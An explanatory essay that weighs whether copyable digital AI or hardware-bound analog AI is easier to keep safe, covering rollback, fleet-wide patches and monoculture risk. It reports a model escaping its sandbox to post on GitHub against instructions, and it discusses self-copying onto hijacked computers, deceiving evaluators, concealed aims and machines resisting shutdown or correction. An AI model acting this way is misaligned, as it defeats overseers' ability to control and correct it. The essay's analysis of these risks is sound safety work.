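# Checkpoints, rollback and fleet-wide patches: is copyable AI easier to keep safe than hardware-bound AI?

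## What it means for an AI to be copyable or bound to its hardware

Most current artificial intelligence consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of learned numbers rather than rules written by a programmer. On a digital computer, those numbers are stored in an ordinary file. An operator can save the file, load it again a month later, run it on ten thousand machines, or replace it on all of them overnight. Some researchers want to build neural networks as physical devices that learn through changes in their own material, mainly because such devices might need far less energy. There may be no file to save from these devices, and what one has learned may be useless in any other, even one from the same production line.

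Is an AI easier to keep safe if its operators can save, restore and re-run it, and update every copy at once, than if its learning is tied to a single device? Or could one fault spread so widely across identical copies that many separate machines would be safer, even though each would need its own correction?

### Weights, and why copies of them work

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good enough, and from then on they determine how the network behaves. The *Glossary* of the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, describes weights as "numerical parameters" that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright,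 Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the largest current networks have about a trillion of them.

An artificial neuron with weights 0.5 and 0.25 and inputs 2 and 4 computes the weighted sum 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. Any computer that can multiply and add will get the same result, whoever made it. This depends on two pieces of engineering.

Digital AI is copyable partly for a physical reason. A digital memory cell holds a voltage, and the circuit that reads the cell treats anything in one range as a 0 and anything in another as a 1. Small differences between chips don't change the result, so a copy of a copy is as good as the first. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) attributes the reproducibility of digital computing to stable signals and hardware whose structure does not change while it computes.

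The other is a convention called the instruction set, a fixed specification of the operations that a type of processor can carry out. Chips with the same instruction set may differ in speed, size and internal design, but software refers only to the specification. The philosopher Johannes Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, calls the instruction set the boundary between software and hardware. A file of weights and the program that uses it can therefore move to any suitable machine and compute the same function there, apart from small rounding differences. From here on, an AI is "copyable" if people can read out its weights exactly and run them on other hardware to compute the same function.

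Engineers save the weights many times during training and afterwards. Each saved copy, with whatever else they need to resume from it, is a checkpoint. A known-good state is an earlier version that people believe is safe because it passed tests or caused no trouble in use, though the tests may have missed something.

### Mortal and immortal computation

The usual terms for this contrast come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He set them out in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, and the abstract appears in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023). *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, another abstract by Hinton, makes the same argument a little more fully. Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacture, but they allow exactly the same model to run on physically different machines. Hinton calls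 such a model immortal. For machines that learn, engineers could give up this ability and use low-power analog hardware, which represents numbers by continuous physical quantities such as voltages. The learning procedure could then exploit the quirks of a particular piece of hardware, though it would have to work without a good model of them. Hinton calls this computation mortal because the learned knowledge dies with the hardware.

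A younger hardware-bound device can still acquire some of an older one's knowledge by learning to imitate its outputs, though Hinton describes this education as "a slow and painful process". Digital copies can share knowledge much faster, because thousands of identical models can each train on different data and then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Here Hinton compares how well the two kinds of machine acquire knowledge, but he does not ask which is easier to repair.

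In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) accept that mortal computation, which ties software to its hardware, rules out duplicating programs or moving them between platforms. They think the savings in energy and hardware cost are worth it. They report that in conventional machines, moving data between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times the power of the arithmetic done on those data.

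Kleiner has tried to turn Hinton's contrast into a definition. A computation is immortal exactly when it can be built from some set of reference computations, carried out in a certain order with the results of some fed into others. For a program, the reference computations are the operations in the instruction set. All other computations are mortal. Any system that can perform an immortal computation must therefore also be able to perform its reference computations, which is why the same program can run on one suitable machine after another.

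The definition is negative, and Kleiner says that nobody yet has a constructive one. He also allows two readings of Hinton. On what he calls the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is a Turing computation (one that an idealised step-by-step computer can carry out) that no outside programmer fully knows. On the ontic reading, it is free of some of the limits of step-by-step computing. The epistemic reading fits awkwardly with the rest of Kleiner's paper, where he holds that programmers can write any Turing computation as a program and that all programs are immortal. A computation that is mortal only because no outside programmer fully knows it would then also count as immortal.

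The epistemic reading is still more useful for questions of safety. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), Bournez reviews proofs that idealised analog computers can compute the same functions as digital ones, once the analog machine has to tolerate small disturbances. So analog devices are probably hard to copy because people lack exact enough access to what is inside them, not because they do something no digital machine could do. From here on, "hardware-bound" describes an AI whose learned behaviour depends on the peculiarities of one physical device.

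### Degrees of copyability

Reading a model's weights and writing to them are separate kinds of access, and a device can offer one without the other. The startup Taalas has built a chip, the HC1, with one particular language model (Llama 3.1 8B) wired into it at manufacture. Wright and colleagues cite it as a sign of how far specialised hardware has already gone. The weights are digital and identical on every chip, so the model can be copied exactly. But nobody can overwrite them, so the manufacturer has to make another chip to correct a weight.

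*Physical Neural Networks with Self-Learning Capabilities* (2024) describes experimental machines in which learned settings are stored digitally but control a non-digital physical network from outside. Anyone can copy the settings, but they may not work well on a second device. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used two devices of the same kind and repeated the training 250 times for each of several classification problems. The training could choose which electrodes carried the input signals, and the preferred choices differed between the two devices.

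Copying is only approximate when the weights themselves are physical quantities. If an engineer writes the earlier neuron's weights, 0.5 and 0.25, into an analog memory, they become electrical conductances and might land at 0.52 and 0.26. The sum would then be 2.08 instead of 2, and the errors would differ on a second chip. Ulmann and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot simply train a network once and copy its weights from one such device to the next. They must train it, or at least fine-tune it, on the system that will run it, and the stored values may drift afterwards.

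How easily a trained model can be moved to another device depends partly on how it was trained. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes a method in which engineers train on a digital computer while simulating the expected noise and drift, then write the weights onto the physical device. The alternative is in-situ training, on the device itself. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, note that some systems trained in situ are delicate, expensive and harder to replicate. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024) addresses a related problem, that models trained on the device do not transfer, with a training technique meant to make transfer reliable. If the technique works on large networks, much of what now looks hardware-bound would become roughly copyable.

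The systems most tightly bound to their hardware have no readable set of weights. In reservoir computing, which Momeni and colleagues describe, researchers feed signals into a complicated physical system, treat it as a black box and train only a final layer that interprets its output. That layer is often ordinary software and easy to copy, but it was fitted to one particular physical system. Living tissue may be even harder to copy. Ulmann and colleagues include cultured neurons and organoids (small lab-grown tissues) among the materials for biological computing, and *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* argues that the distinction between signal and hardware breaks down in biological computation. If that is right, there is no separate list of learned values to save, however good the measuring instruments. Imitating the system's outputs, Hinton's slow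 route, would be almost the only way left to copy what it had learned.

Hardware-bound AI is at an earlier stage of development than copyable AI. Momeni and colleagues describe physical neural networks as a niche research area with small-scale laboratory demonstrations. Wright and colleagues put the largest programmable analog arrays at around a million weights each, and the total on any one chip at under 100 million. Nobody has built a hardware-bound system on the scale of the leading digital models, so claims about how such systems would behave in large numbers are mostly extrapolation.

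### What lies outside the weights

An AI system includes more than its weights. NTIA defines an AI model as one component of an information system, and the other components can matter a great deal for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a calendar. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent starts afresh each time someone calls it. Whatever carries over is stored in conversation history, memory logs and system prompts (standing instructions). All of this is external state, which affects the AI's behaviour but lies outside the weights.

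Suppose a travel company runs an assistant that books hotels and keeps a memory file of what it learns on the job. After an update, the assistant starts booking rooms without asking the customer first. That week it also adds a line to its memory file: "Customers find confirmation requests annoying; skip them." The engineers notice the unwanted bookings and restore last month's weights, which had passed every test, but they don't change the memory file. The next morning the restored model reads the new line, and the assistant keeps booking rooms without asking.

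Here the weights are back in a known-good state, but the assistant as a whole isn't. Last month's tests covered those weights with last month's memory file, and nobody tested them with the line about confirmations. A hardware-bound AI could have the same problem if it kept notes or a log outside the device.

### Four operations and what they require

People debating whether copyable AI is easier to correct tend to conflate several ways operators might use a copy, though these uses need different equipment.

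Restoring a saved state means returning the AI to how it was at an earlier moment. This requires reading the state when saving it and writing it back later. A digital model allows both. An analog device allows them with some error, so the restored state only approximates the saved one. The HC1 chip does not allow writing, but its weights do not change in use, so there is no learning to undo. Nobody can read the state of a black-box reservoir or a piece of living tissue, so it cannot be saved in the first place.

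Rollback means reverting a harmful update by replacing the current version with an earlier checkpoint. It requires everything that restoring a checkpoint requires, plus a record of which version ran when, what changed between versions, and which older versions people had reason to trust. Without that record, an operator can restore any saved checkpoint but has no good way to choose among them. If nobody saved a checkpoint before the update, an operator can't roll back even a copyable model.

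Reproducing a fault means making the AI do the same wrong thing again so that people can study it. This requires the same inputs and surroundings as well as the saved state. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents recover from errors, shows how much this can involve. Each of its checkpoints holds the state of the agent's environment just after an error, the history the agent could see, the task, the tool configuration and the procedure for restoring it all. The model may act only after the restored environment passes checks against data such as recorded tool outputs and database values. Even with the starting point restored, a replay of a finished run can take a different course, for example if one of the agent's commands depends on the network.

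The last of the four concerns the whole fleet, meaning all the running units or copies that one operator is responsible for. A patch is a change meant to remove one fault and leave the rest of the system unchanged. To send one patch to the whole fleet, the operator needs a channel to every unit or copy and the ability to change its state. A company has such a channel to the copies on its own servers, but not to copies that the public has downloaded and runs on other computers. Hardware-bound devices may be easy to reach, but new weights that fix one device may be wrong for the next. The operator could instead send every device the same training examples, but each device would then have to learn the correction for itself.

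## The case that copyable AI is easier to correct

The case for copyable AI starts from the expectation that developers will make mistakes. Being able to save, restore or patch an AI would hardly matter if they could get it right on the first attempt. But if mistakes are inevitable, the safer kind of AI may be the one whose mistakes are easier to find and undo.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar argument in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, disputes several passages of the essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Belrose replied in the comments.

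### The argument in five steps

1. Developers will certainly make errors that they fail to catch before release. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that test conditions never perfectly match real use.
2. If developers saved the model before an error got in, they can undo the error in the model. Belrose points out that they can roll an AI back to a previous state whenever they want. OpenAI holds that developers must pair testing before release with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.
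3. A test of one copy is evidence about all the others, because they have the same weights. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, relies on this when he imagines a digital mind that makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, modifies each one differently and tests them all at length. It then deletes the copies whose modifications did harm or made no difference. Sotala credits the idea to Carl Shulman.
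4. A fix that works on one copy works on all of them. This step combines two properties that Nick Bostrom ascribes to digital minds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, people could edit such minds cheaply without damaging them, and could duplicate them without limit.
5. Developers can therefore learn by trial and error at a cost that no school, employer or other institution that trains people can match. Belrose and Pope, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, write that developers can run large numbers of experiments and reset the AI's "memories" each time. The AI then can't adapt to what the experimenters do, "very much unlike experiments in psychology and social science".

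A company could start a hundred copies of an assistant from the same checkpoint, give each a different correction and test them all in the same difficult conversation. A college comparing a hundred ways of teaching tact would need different trainees for each, and it couldn't return any of them to how they were before the course. Sotala puts the cost of raising a child in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and says that copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it.

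Even people who think AI is very hard to control accept parts of this argument. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that automated processes "grow" modern AIs and no human designs or codes them, which is a reason to expect errors. Sam Marks, commenting under Byrnes's essay, agrees with Belrose and Pope that developers have advantages with neural networks that nobody has with people, including being better able to find out which methods of correction work. His main worry is about AIs that are much smarter than the smartest humans and work where people can't easily monitor them.

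Belrose and Pope compare AI with people, though, and only some of their reasons apply to a comparison with hardware-bound AI. They also argue that developers have full control over what an AI perceives. The owner of a hardware-bound device could also control what it perceives and decide what to reward it for. But the owner couldn't reset the device exactly or run many identical ones side by side, and might not be able to edit what it had learned. If copyable AI is easier to correct than hardware-bound AI, it must be mostly because of these differences.

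### Copying as a source of power

Much of the material for this argument comes from Sotala's paper, which lists reasons why digital minds might outdo people, not ways for operators to keep an AI safe. He judges these advantages by "optimization power", a mind's general ability to achieve its goals. He worries that digital minds might end up with more of this power than humanity and pursue very different goals. A post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) treats his list as possible evidence for a "Decisive Advantage Thesis", the claim that future AIs could have significant and perhaps decisive advantages over humans.

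In Sotala's example, a digital mind tests changes on copies of itself, so presumably it also decides which changes count as harmful. He suggests that a mind could use such tests to avoid changes that would make it worse at pursuing its original goals. The tests would protect the mind from its own mistakes, but if its original goals were faulty, they would also help it resist correction.

His example of restoring a saved state concerns the productivity of an upload, a hypothetical human mind moved onto a computer. Someone copies the upload while it is rested and motivated, lets it work until it begins to tire, then deletes it and starts again from the rested "snapshot". An operator could use much the same technique to correct a faulty model.

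An AI that could copy itself might also use that ability to escape its operators. Sotala estimates that a single digital mind could spawn 12,000 copies on hijacked computers. He assumes that it could take over as many machines as the best malware of the time, that each machine had a hundred times the power of a 2012 personal computer, and that one mind needed 10¹³ calculations per second. If a mind needed a thousand times more, it could make only 12 copies. Whatever the number, the operator would have no channel for rolling those copies back.

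Bostrom's list in *Superintelligence 5* similarly includes editing and duplication among the reasons why synthetic minds could be much more intelligent than biological ones. Another item looks closer to safety, saying that digital minds could have well-aligned goals because they are duplicates. This presumably means aligned with one another, and copying a mind with a bad goal produces many minds that share it.

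In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Robin Hanson describes the structures in human brains as a kind of code that can't yet be moved out of them. Once people can move it to artificial hardware, as in his book *The Age of Em*, he expects it to compete with human-written software on roughly equal terms. Sotala reports Hanson's earlier estimate that copyable workers could rapidly dominate large parts of the economy, because employers could copy whichever mind accepted the lowest wage until they needed no more workers of that type. The most-copied mind would then be the cheapest one, which might not be the one with the best safety record.

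Sotala, Bostrom and Hanson give good reasons to think that copying and editing would be powerful tools. To conclude that these tools make AI safer, we must also assume that the people who want to correct the AI control the copies. Belrose, Pope and OpenAI, by contrast, argue about safety directly.

### What access to the weights gives

Belrose and Pope call AIs "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". Byrnes is tired of arguing about those words and instead offers statements he hopes everyone can accept. One is that people who train a large language model can look at any of its billions of weights and at its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and can change the weights by gradient descent, the standard training method. Nobody can do this to a brain, because even a mouse has far too many neurons to measure and manipulate them all in real time.

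Less encouragingly, he also says it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model that reliably answers a certain prompt with "apple" didn't answer "banana". Aircraft designers could explain much sooner why their plane tended to pitch left at unusually low air pressure. Sotala replied in the comments that he expects researchers to have a rigorous theory and tools for such questions in less than a decade, as long as the field doesn't keep switching to entirely different designs. Nate Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, thinks that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that slow progress in understanding them undermines that hope.

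Understanding a model may matter less for correcting its faults than this dispute suggests. Developers with a hundred examples of bad answers and a hundred better ones can train a model towards the better ones without knowing which weights caused the trouble. But they need to be able to tell which answers are bad. Marks worries that an AI trained to produce what looks good to human evaluators will learn to deceive them, for example by making subtle errors that they miss or by tampering with the sensors they rely on. Training can reward such deception only once the AI is capable of it, so he thinks the problem might emerge suddenly as models grow. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* makes the related objection that human graders who prefer a system's outputs wouldn't necessarily prefer the system itself.

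If Marks is right, running many trials doesn't solve this problem and might make it worse. Developers could run a thousand experiments, keep the version with the best scores each time, and end up with the version that was best at hiding its errors.

### Copies that keep learning

Belrose and Pope's claim about experiments depends on the AI in use being the same one that developers tested. Byrnes doubts that this will hold, because he expects powerful AI to be more like a brain, which changes its weights as it thinks and works (online learning). Even reading the morning newspaper would make such an AI different from the one in the experiments, and the earlier results would be "invalid (or at least, open to question)". He grants that the objection doesn't apply to language models, which don't change their weights in this way.

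Belrose replies in the comments under Byrnes's essay that developers can make online learning part of the experiment by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and observing the results. She accepts that online learning is less stable than learning from a fixed body of data, but says the instability damages an AI's abilities as well as its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended). She would worry only if someone showed that it damages alignment significantly more than abilities, and in ways developers wouldn't notice during training and testing.

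Sotala also thought Byrnes had put the point too strongly. He argued that if researchers had spent a year observing him, with access to his thoughts and the ability to reset his memory, his reading one newspaper wouldn't make their models of him worthless. Even learning how much AI might transform the world hadn't changed how he walks or brushes his teeth.

Byrnes agreed about the newspaper but said that the better comparison was with how people's values can change over years. He asked what would happen if anyone could instantly clone an adult human. He thinks employers would more often clone a capable generalist than a specialist who already knew the job, because there are too many combinations of specialties. One task might require knowledge of rural Florida zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness. Employers would expect the clone to work out whatever it didn't know, as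 a startup founder does. He expects AIs to do the same and to keep learning indefinitely, so he dislikes plans in which developers test an AI in a standard way and then assume that it won't change much in use.

Belrose's proposal probably helps less the longer the AI works between tests. Developers who let a copy learn for a week in each of fifty workplaces will have a fair idea of what a week's learning does, but they will know much less about a copy that has spent two years on Florida zoning. If ten thousand copies start from one checkpoint and learn separately for that long, the operator will learn little about the rest by testing one, and a fix made for one may not suit another. The operator would then be in a similar position to the owner of a fleet of hardware-bound machines, but could still save every copy before it learned more, study the saved version, and go back to it if something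 went wrong. Online learning therefore weakens the steps of the argument about shared tests and shared fixes much more than the step about saved states.

Operators could keep the copies alike by resetting them every night. But each reset would erase the learning that made Byrnes's generalist worth having, so they might be reluctant to do it.

### Noticing the fault and choosing to act

A saved state is useful only if someone notices the fault in time and decides to roll back. Suppose an AI develops a hundred serious faults, and its operator notices sixty of them before they do lasting harm and acts on fifty. Perfect rollback would correct all fifty, while a method that worked four times out of five would correct forty. The other fifty faults would go uncorrected with either method.

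OpenAI's staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods, and it did things that the company's tests before deployment hadn't caught. In one case OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block its external access, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from failures like this one, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows the whole course of its work, then restored limited access. The company says it could find and address the problems because it had kept the deployment limited and monitored.

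This is good evidence that developers can learn from errors they didn't foresee, but the conditions were favourable. The model had few users, OpenAI was watching them, and pausing an internal tool presumably costs a company much less than withdrawing a popular product. Even so, OpenAI couldn't undo everything. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries in the benchmark cite it. The results were harmless, and even useful to the other participants. If the model had published something dangerous, pausing it or restoring an earlier version wouldn't have made the information secret again.

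Even when a correction is possible, people may choose not to make it. Byrnes supposes, for the sake of argument, that controlling AI has an easy technical solution, and still thinks a catastrophic takeover is likely because some people won't use it. Some will badly want to achieve a goal, and so will want an AI that pursues it relentlessly. Others will think it unethical to make only subservient AIs with no aspirations of their own, and a few will just want to see what happens. None of these people would have a use for an earlier, more obedient checkpoint, because they wouldn't regard the loss of obedience as a fault.

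Learning by trial also takes time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI progress speeds up dramatically, there will by default be no time for "slow trial and error". Copies help only partly, by letting developers run many trials at once. If a fault appears only after six months of use by real customers, finding it still takes six months, even with a thousand copies.

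In the longer run, Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next, in a process that looks as if it can continue indefinitely. Ryan Greenblatt, also commenting under Byrnes's essay, thinks this works if each generation can ensure the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense. He doesn't think it clearly works if developers can only use monitoring and other safeguards to stop the next generation from causing a catastrophe. AIs smarter than humans might all conceal their real aims and turn against people once they were doing work that was extremely hard for a human to oversee. Marks agreed that there are reasonable hopes for such a process, but asked Belrose and Pope for an argument beyond "it feels like this should work because of iterative design".

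## The case that hardware-bound AI keeps faults contained

If a company can update every copy of an AI overnight, a bad update can damage them all just as quickly. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Someone who prefers hardware-bound AI can accept that separate machines are harder to correct, as long as fewer of them go wrong at once.

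Suppose a company runs copies of one appointment assistant at 3,000 clinics, and in training it picked up the rule that patients who cancel twice have lost interest. From the first day, none of the clinics offers these patients another appointment. If each clinic had a hardware-bound device that learned from its own records, a few devices might pick up the same rule, but most clinics would keep offering these patients appointments. Separate devices would also be harder to sabotage. An intruder who alters the company's master copy can reach every clinic with the next update. With hardware-bound devices, the intruder would have to alter them one at a time, and a change that worked on one might not work on the next.

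A hardware-bound AI also can't copy itself to other machines, so an operator who switches off its device knows that the same mind isn't running elsewhere. The digital mind Sotala describes could spread to thousands of hijacked computers, and its operator might never find them all.

Few authors have compared how easily people can correct the two kinds of AI. Hinton compares how well they learn, Ororbia and Friston focus on energy and survival, and critics of uniform systems mostly compare one digital system with several. The case above draws premises from their work, but the conclusion that hardware-bound AI is safer is mostly other people's inference.

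### Pooled learning and pooled faults

Geoffrey Hinton told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that when digital copies of a model with a trillion weights average their weight changes, they share on the order of a trillion bits, in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A University of Toronto report on one of his talks gives this ability to copy and share as one reason he began warning about AI in 2023. In his lecture abstract, Hinton concludes that digital intelligence may soon be much more intelligent than people, who probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control.

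So his worry is how capable digital AI will become. He even suggests that digital intelligences should be less susceptible to religion and wars, because they are immortal and did not evolve.

When copies pool their learning, how strongly a fault affects them all depends on how many of them learned it. Suppose a thousand copies average their changes, and a malicious customer teaches one of them to raise a certain weight by 0.5. Every copy then receives the average change, 0.0005, which is probably too small to matter. But if 600 copies serve customers who reward flattery, and each of those copies raises the weight by 0.5, all thousand copies will raise it by 0.3, including the 400 that didn't learn the fault themselves. Afterwards the operator has no unaffected copy to compare with the rest, unless someone saved one.

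A critic in the OhmyNews article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") thinks Hinton's picture misleads the public. Like Byrnes, the critic notes that large language models don't learn while they are in use, and adds that they don't store new weights and distribute them to other copies by themselves. This makes the worry less urgent for current models, because a shared fault would arrive with the next release, after the developer had a chance to test for it. The worry would return in full if developers built the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, which keeps learning as it works, and let its copies merge what they learned.

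Faults can also spread without any exchange of weights. According to the Bengali-language news outlet Ajker Patrika, Hinton discussed rogue agents in a Guardian interview after a swarm of AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He said that until recently people had dismissed as science fiction the idea that such agents would learn to communicate when their makers thought they couldn't. Hardware-bound agents could also send each other messages, so binding an AI to its hardware would not by itself prevent faults from spreading this way.

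Binding AI to hardware also would not prevent a young device from learning an older one's mistakes. In *Hinton*, a forum post about "uncopyable" analog hardware, the blogger the gears to ascension (2023) points out that a student trained to imitate a teacher's outputs copies the mistakes as well. The blogger also doubts that such hardware would prevent all copying. People might scan a trained chip, use another AI to convert the scan into settings for a new one, and then train the new chip to imitate the old. The copy would be inexact, but perhaps closer than imitation alone could achieve, and it might be good enough for a thief.

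People who discuss deliberately uncopyable AI on forums tend to make a more modest claim, that it would give humanity more time. An AI less capable than people might become much more powerful by copying itself many times, or by adjusting its own weights to produce a stronger successor. Preventing both would help only if AI stayed less capable than people for a while, if it would otherwise have chosen one of those routes, and if people used the delay well.

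### Machines that maintain themselves

Ororbia and Friston want machines that keep themselves going, as organisms do. The simplest kind holds essential quantities, such as temperature or stored power, near fixed targets. A more advanced kind anticipates trouble and adjusts the targets beforehand, and the most advanced kind also repairs and reproduces itself. One of their examples is the homeostat, an early machine by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Whenever its controlled variables left the desired range, it kept switching configurations until they returned. It could also adapt to physical damage.

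A hardware-bound machine that could work around a broken part might depend less on its operator for repairs, because nobody would need to restore a saved state. But Ororbia and Friston acknowledge that programs tied to the fate of their hardware "could be brittle and lack the universality often sought in intelligent systems research". They also say of humans, animals and other organisms that "if something goes wrong, such entities die", and they offer this as a reason why living things behave intelligently, not as a safety measure. Someone arguing for containment can add that whatever a faulty machine had learned would be lost with it. But that would include everything useful, and the fault might do a great deal of harm first.

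Self-repair also restores what the machine is built to maintain, which may not be what its operator wants. For example, a hospital delivery robot that keeps its battery above 60% might start unplugging a medicine fridge so that it can charge. A technician could lower the target to 20%, but if the robot's repair process treats the new setting as damage, it will restore the old one. The technician would then have to override the repair process before correcting anything else.

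Their definition of a mortal computer requires goals that support its own persistence. A machine with such goals might resist being switched off, which is one of the faults people most want to be able to correct. They also write, approvingly, that such a bionic entity might be able to "break its own rules". Their most advanced machines also reproduce, possibly with mutations, so offspring could inherit a design fault even if they inherited nothing the parent had learned. They expect that such a machine might have moral status and be able to suffer, in which case destroying a faulty unit would no longer be a simple way to contain its fault.

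The self-maintaining machines of Ororbia and Friston are therefore weak support for the view that hardware-bound AI is safer. A simpler device that learned in its own material but did not repair or reproduce itself would support that view better.

### One system in many places

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) had already applied the argument against uniform systems to Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity*. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and they compare a world of Windows machines to a farm with a single crop. Worms such as NIMDA and Slammer spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same weaknesses. The paper's publisher, a trade association, had warned of the security dangers during the antitrust case against Microsoft, though Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues say they reached their conclusions independently.

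Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversity. A second generator protects a hospital if the first breaks down by chance, but a second computer with the same flaw gives no protection against an attack that can reach both. They therefore recommend using more than one kind of machine and operating system. Similarly, if a certain sentence makes the appointment assistant reveal patients' records, a hundred backup copies will reveal them too.

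This is probably the best argument for hardware-bound AI, but it relies on an analogy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics (2026)*, a philosophical assessment of the objections to using one algorithm everywhere, warns against accepting a quick comparison with agriculture. A shared model that decides who gets a loan might never face a threat comparable to crop blights or computer worms.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that uniformity can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms hire in random order from the same pool, each choosing the best remaining candidate. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm, which is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list, so the firm that chooses second has to take the second name on it. If they judge separately, the second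 firm makes its own assessment of the remaining candidates.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose that each firm hires people of average quality 70 when both use their own judgement. A firm that buys the algorithm while its rival doesn't gets 74, and the rival gets 66. If both buy it, each gets 68. Whatever its rival does, a firm gains by buying (74 instead of 70, or 68 instead of 66), so both buy and both end up worse off than before. These figures are invented, but Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same thing can happen for any level of human accuracy, under two conditions:

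- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must on average be better than the second name on that list.
- The firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

The proof shows that some more accurate algorithm will create this trap, not that every one will. A perfect algorithm wouldn't, because the two firms would hire the two best people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* similarly concludes that considerations of information favour variety, provided that the single algorithm is only as good as each of the varied ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture (2026)* puts a limit on the loss of overall welfare in another model of hiring and finds that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there, but it doesn't settle the question for other models. Uniformity can therefore do harm,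 but a single system that is much better than the alternatives may still be worth using.

A measure of overall welfare can hide harm to particular people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) considers a job applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use similar software. It reports that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on one vendor, HireVue. Human recruiters also share biases, but the amount of bias varies between firms. In one study it cites, 21% of firms were responsible for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant had some chance of finding a fairer employer.

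They extend the idea of monoculture to systems that share components without being identical. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made different models fail the same people, while sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects that depended on how it was adapted. They tested ordinary digital models, but the result on training data counts against the containment argument. If the clinics' 3,000 hardware-bound devices all learned from the same historical records, they might all learn to give up on patients who cancel twice, however much their circuits differed. Separate hardware should contain faults that come from one device's quirks or experience, but it offers much less protection against faults learned from shared training data.

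### Whether operators would choose variety

Defenders of copyable AI mainly reply that its operators don't have to keep every copy the same. They can stage a rollout, releasing a change to a small part of the fleet first and widening it only if no trouble appears. The appointment company could update 30 clinics in the first week and the other 2,970 later. The company could also use models from several developers and avoid merging what its copies learn. Even a standard product can include variety. In March 2006, Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resilient to viruses and worms, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Geer felt vindicated but insisted that the risks of Microsoft's virtual monoculture hadn't changed.

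An operator of hardware-bound AI has no similar way to get the advantages of copying, because a device's state can't be backed up if nobody can read it. Copyable AI can thus have much of the containment that hardware-bound AI offers, and still have saved states when containment fails. This seems to me the strongest point in copyable AI's favour. But staged rollouts and varied models don't bring back a stolen or downloaded copy, so hardware-bound AI keeps its advantage in those cases.

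But operators may not choose to run different models even when they can. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, each firm has good reason to buy the shared algorithm, even though both would be better off if neither used it. Bommasani and colleagues note that sharing is also cheaper, because many users split the cost of building a system. A company that ran four different models at its clinics would have to test and maintain all four, while much of the benefit might go to patients and other companies. A staged rollout costs less and protects the company's own reputation, so I expect staged rollouts to be much more common than varied models.

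Haste could undermine even those. Geer and colleagues say that Microsoft had a history of shipping software as early as it could, and that within days or even hours too many people were using it for anyone to dislodge it. By 2003 the company had become willing to delay products for security reasons. Geer and colleagues took this as further evidence of monopoly, because only Microsoft no longer needed to ship on time. If they are right, competition has mixed effects on safety, because more rivals would mean more variety but less time for each to test its products. Rather than rely on the market, they proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50% of those installed in a critical industry or in government.

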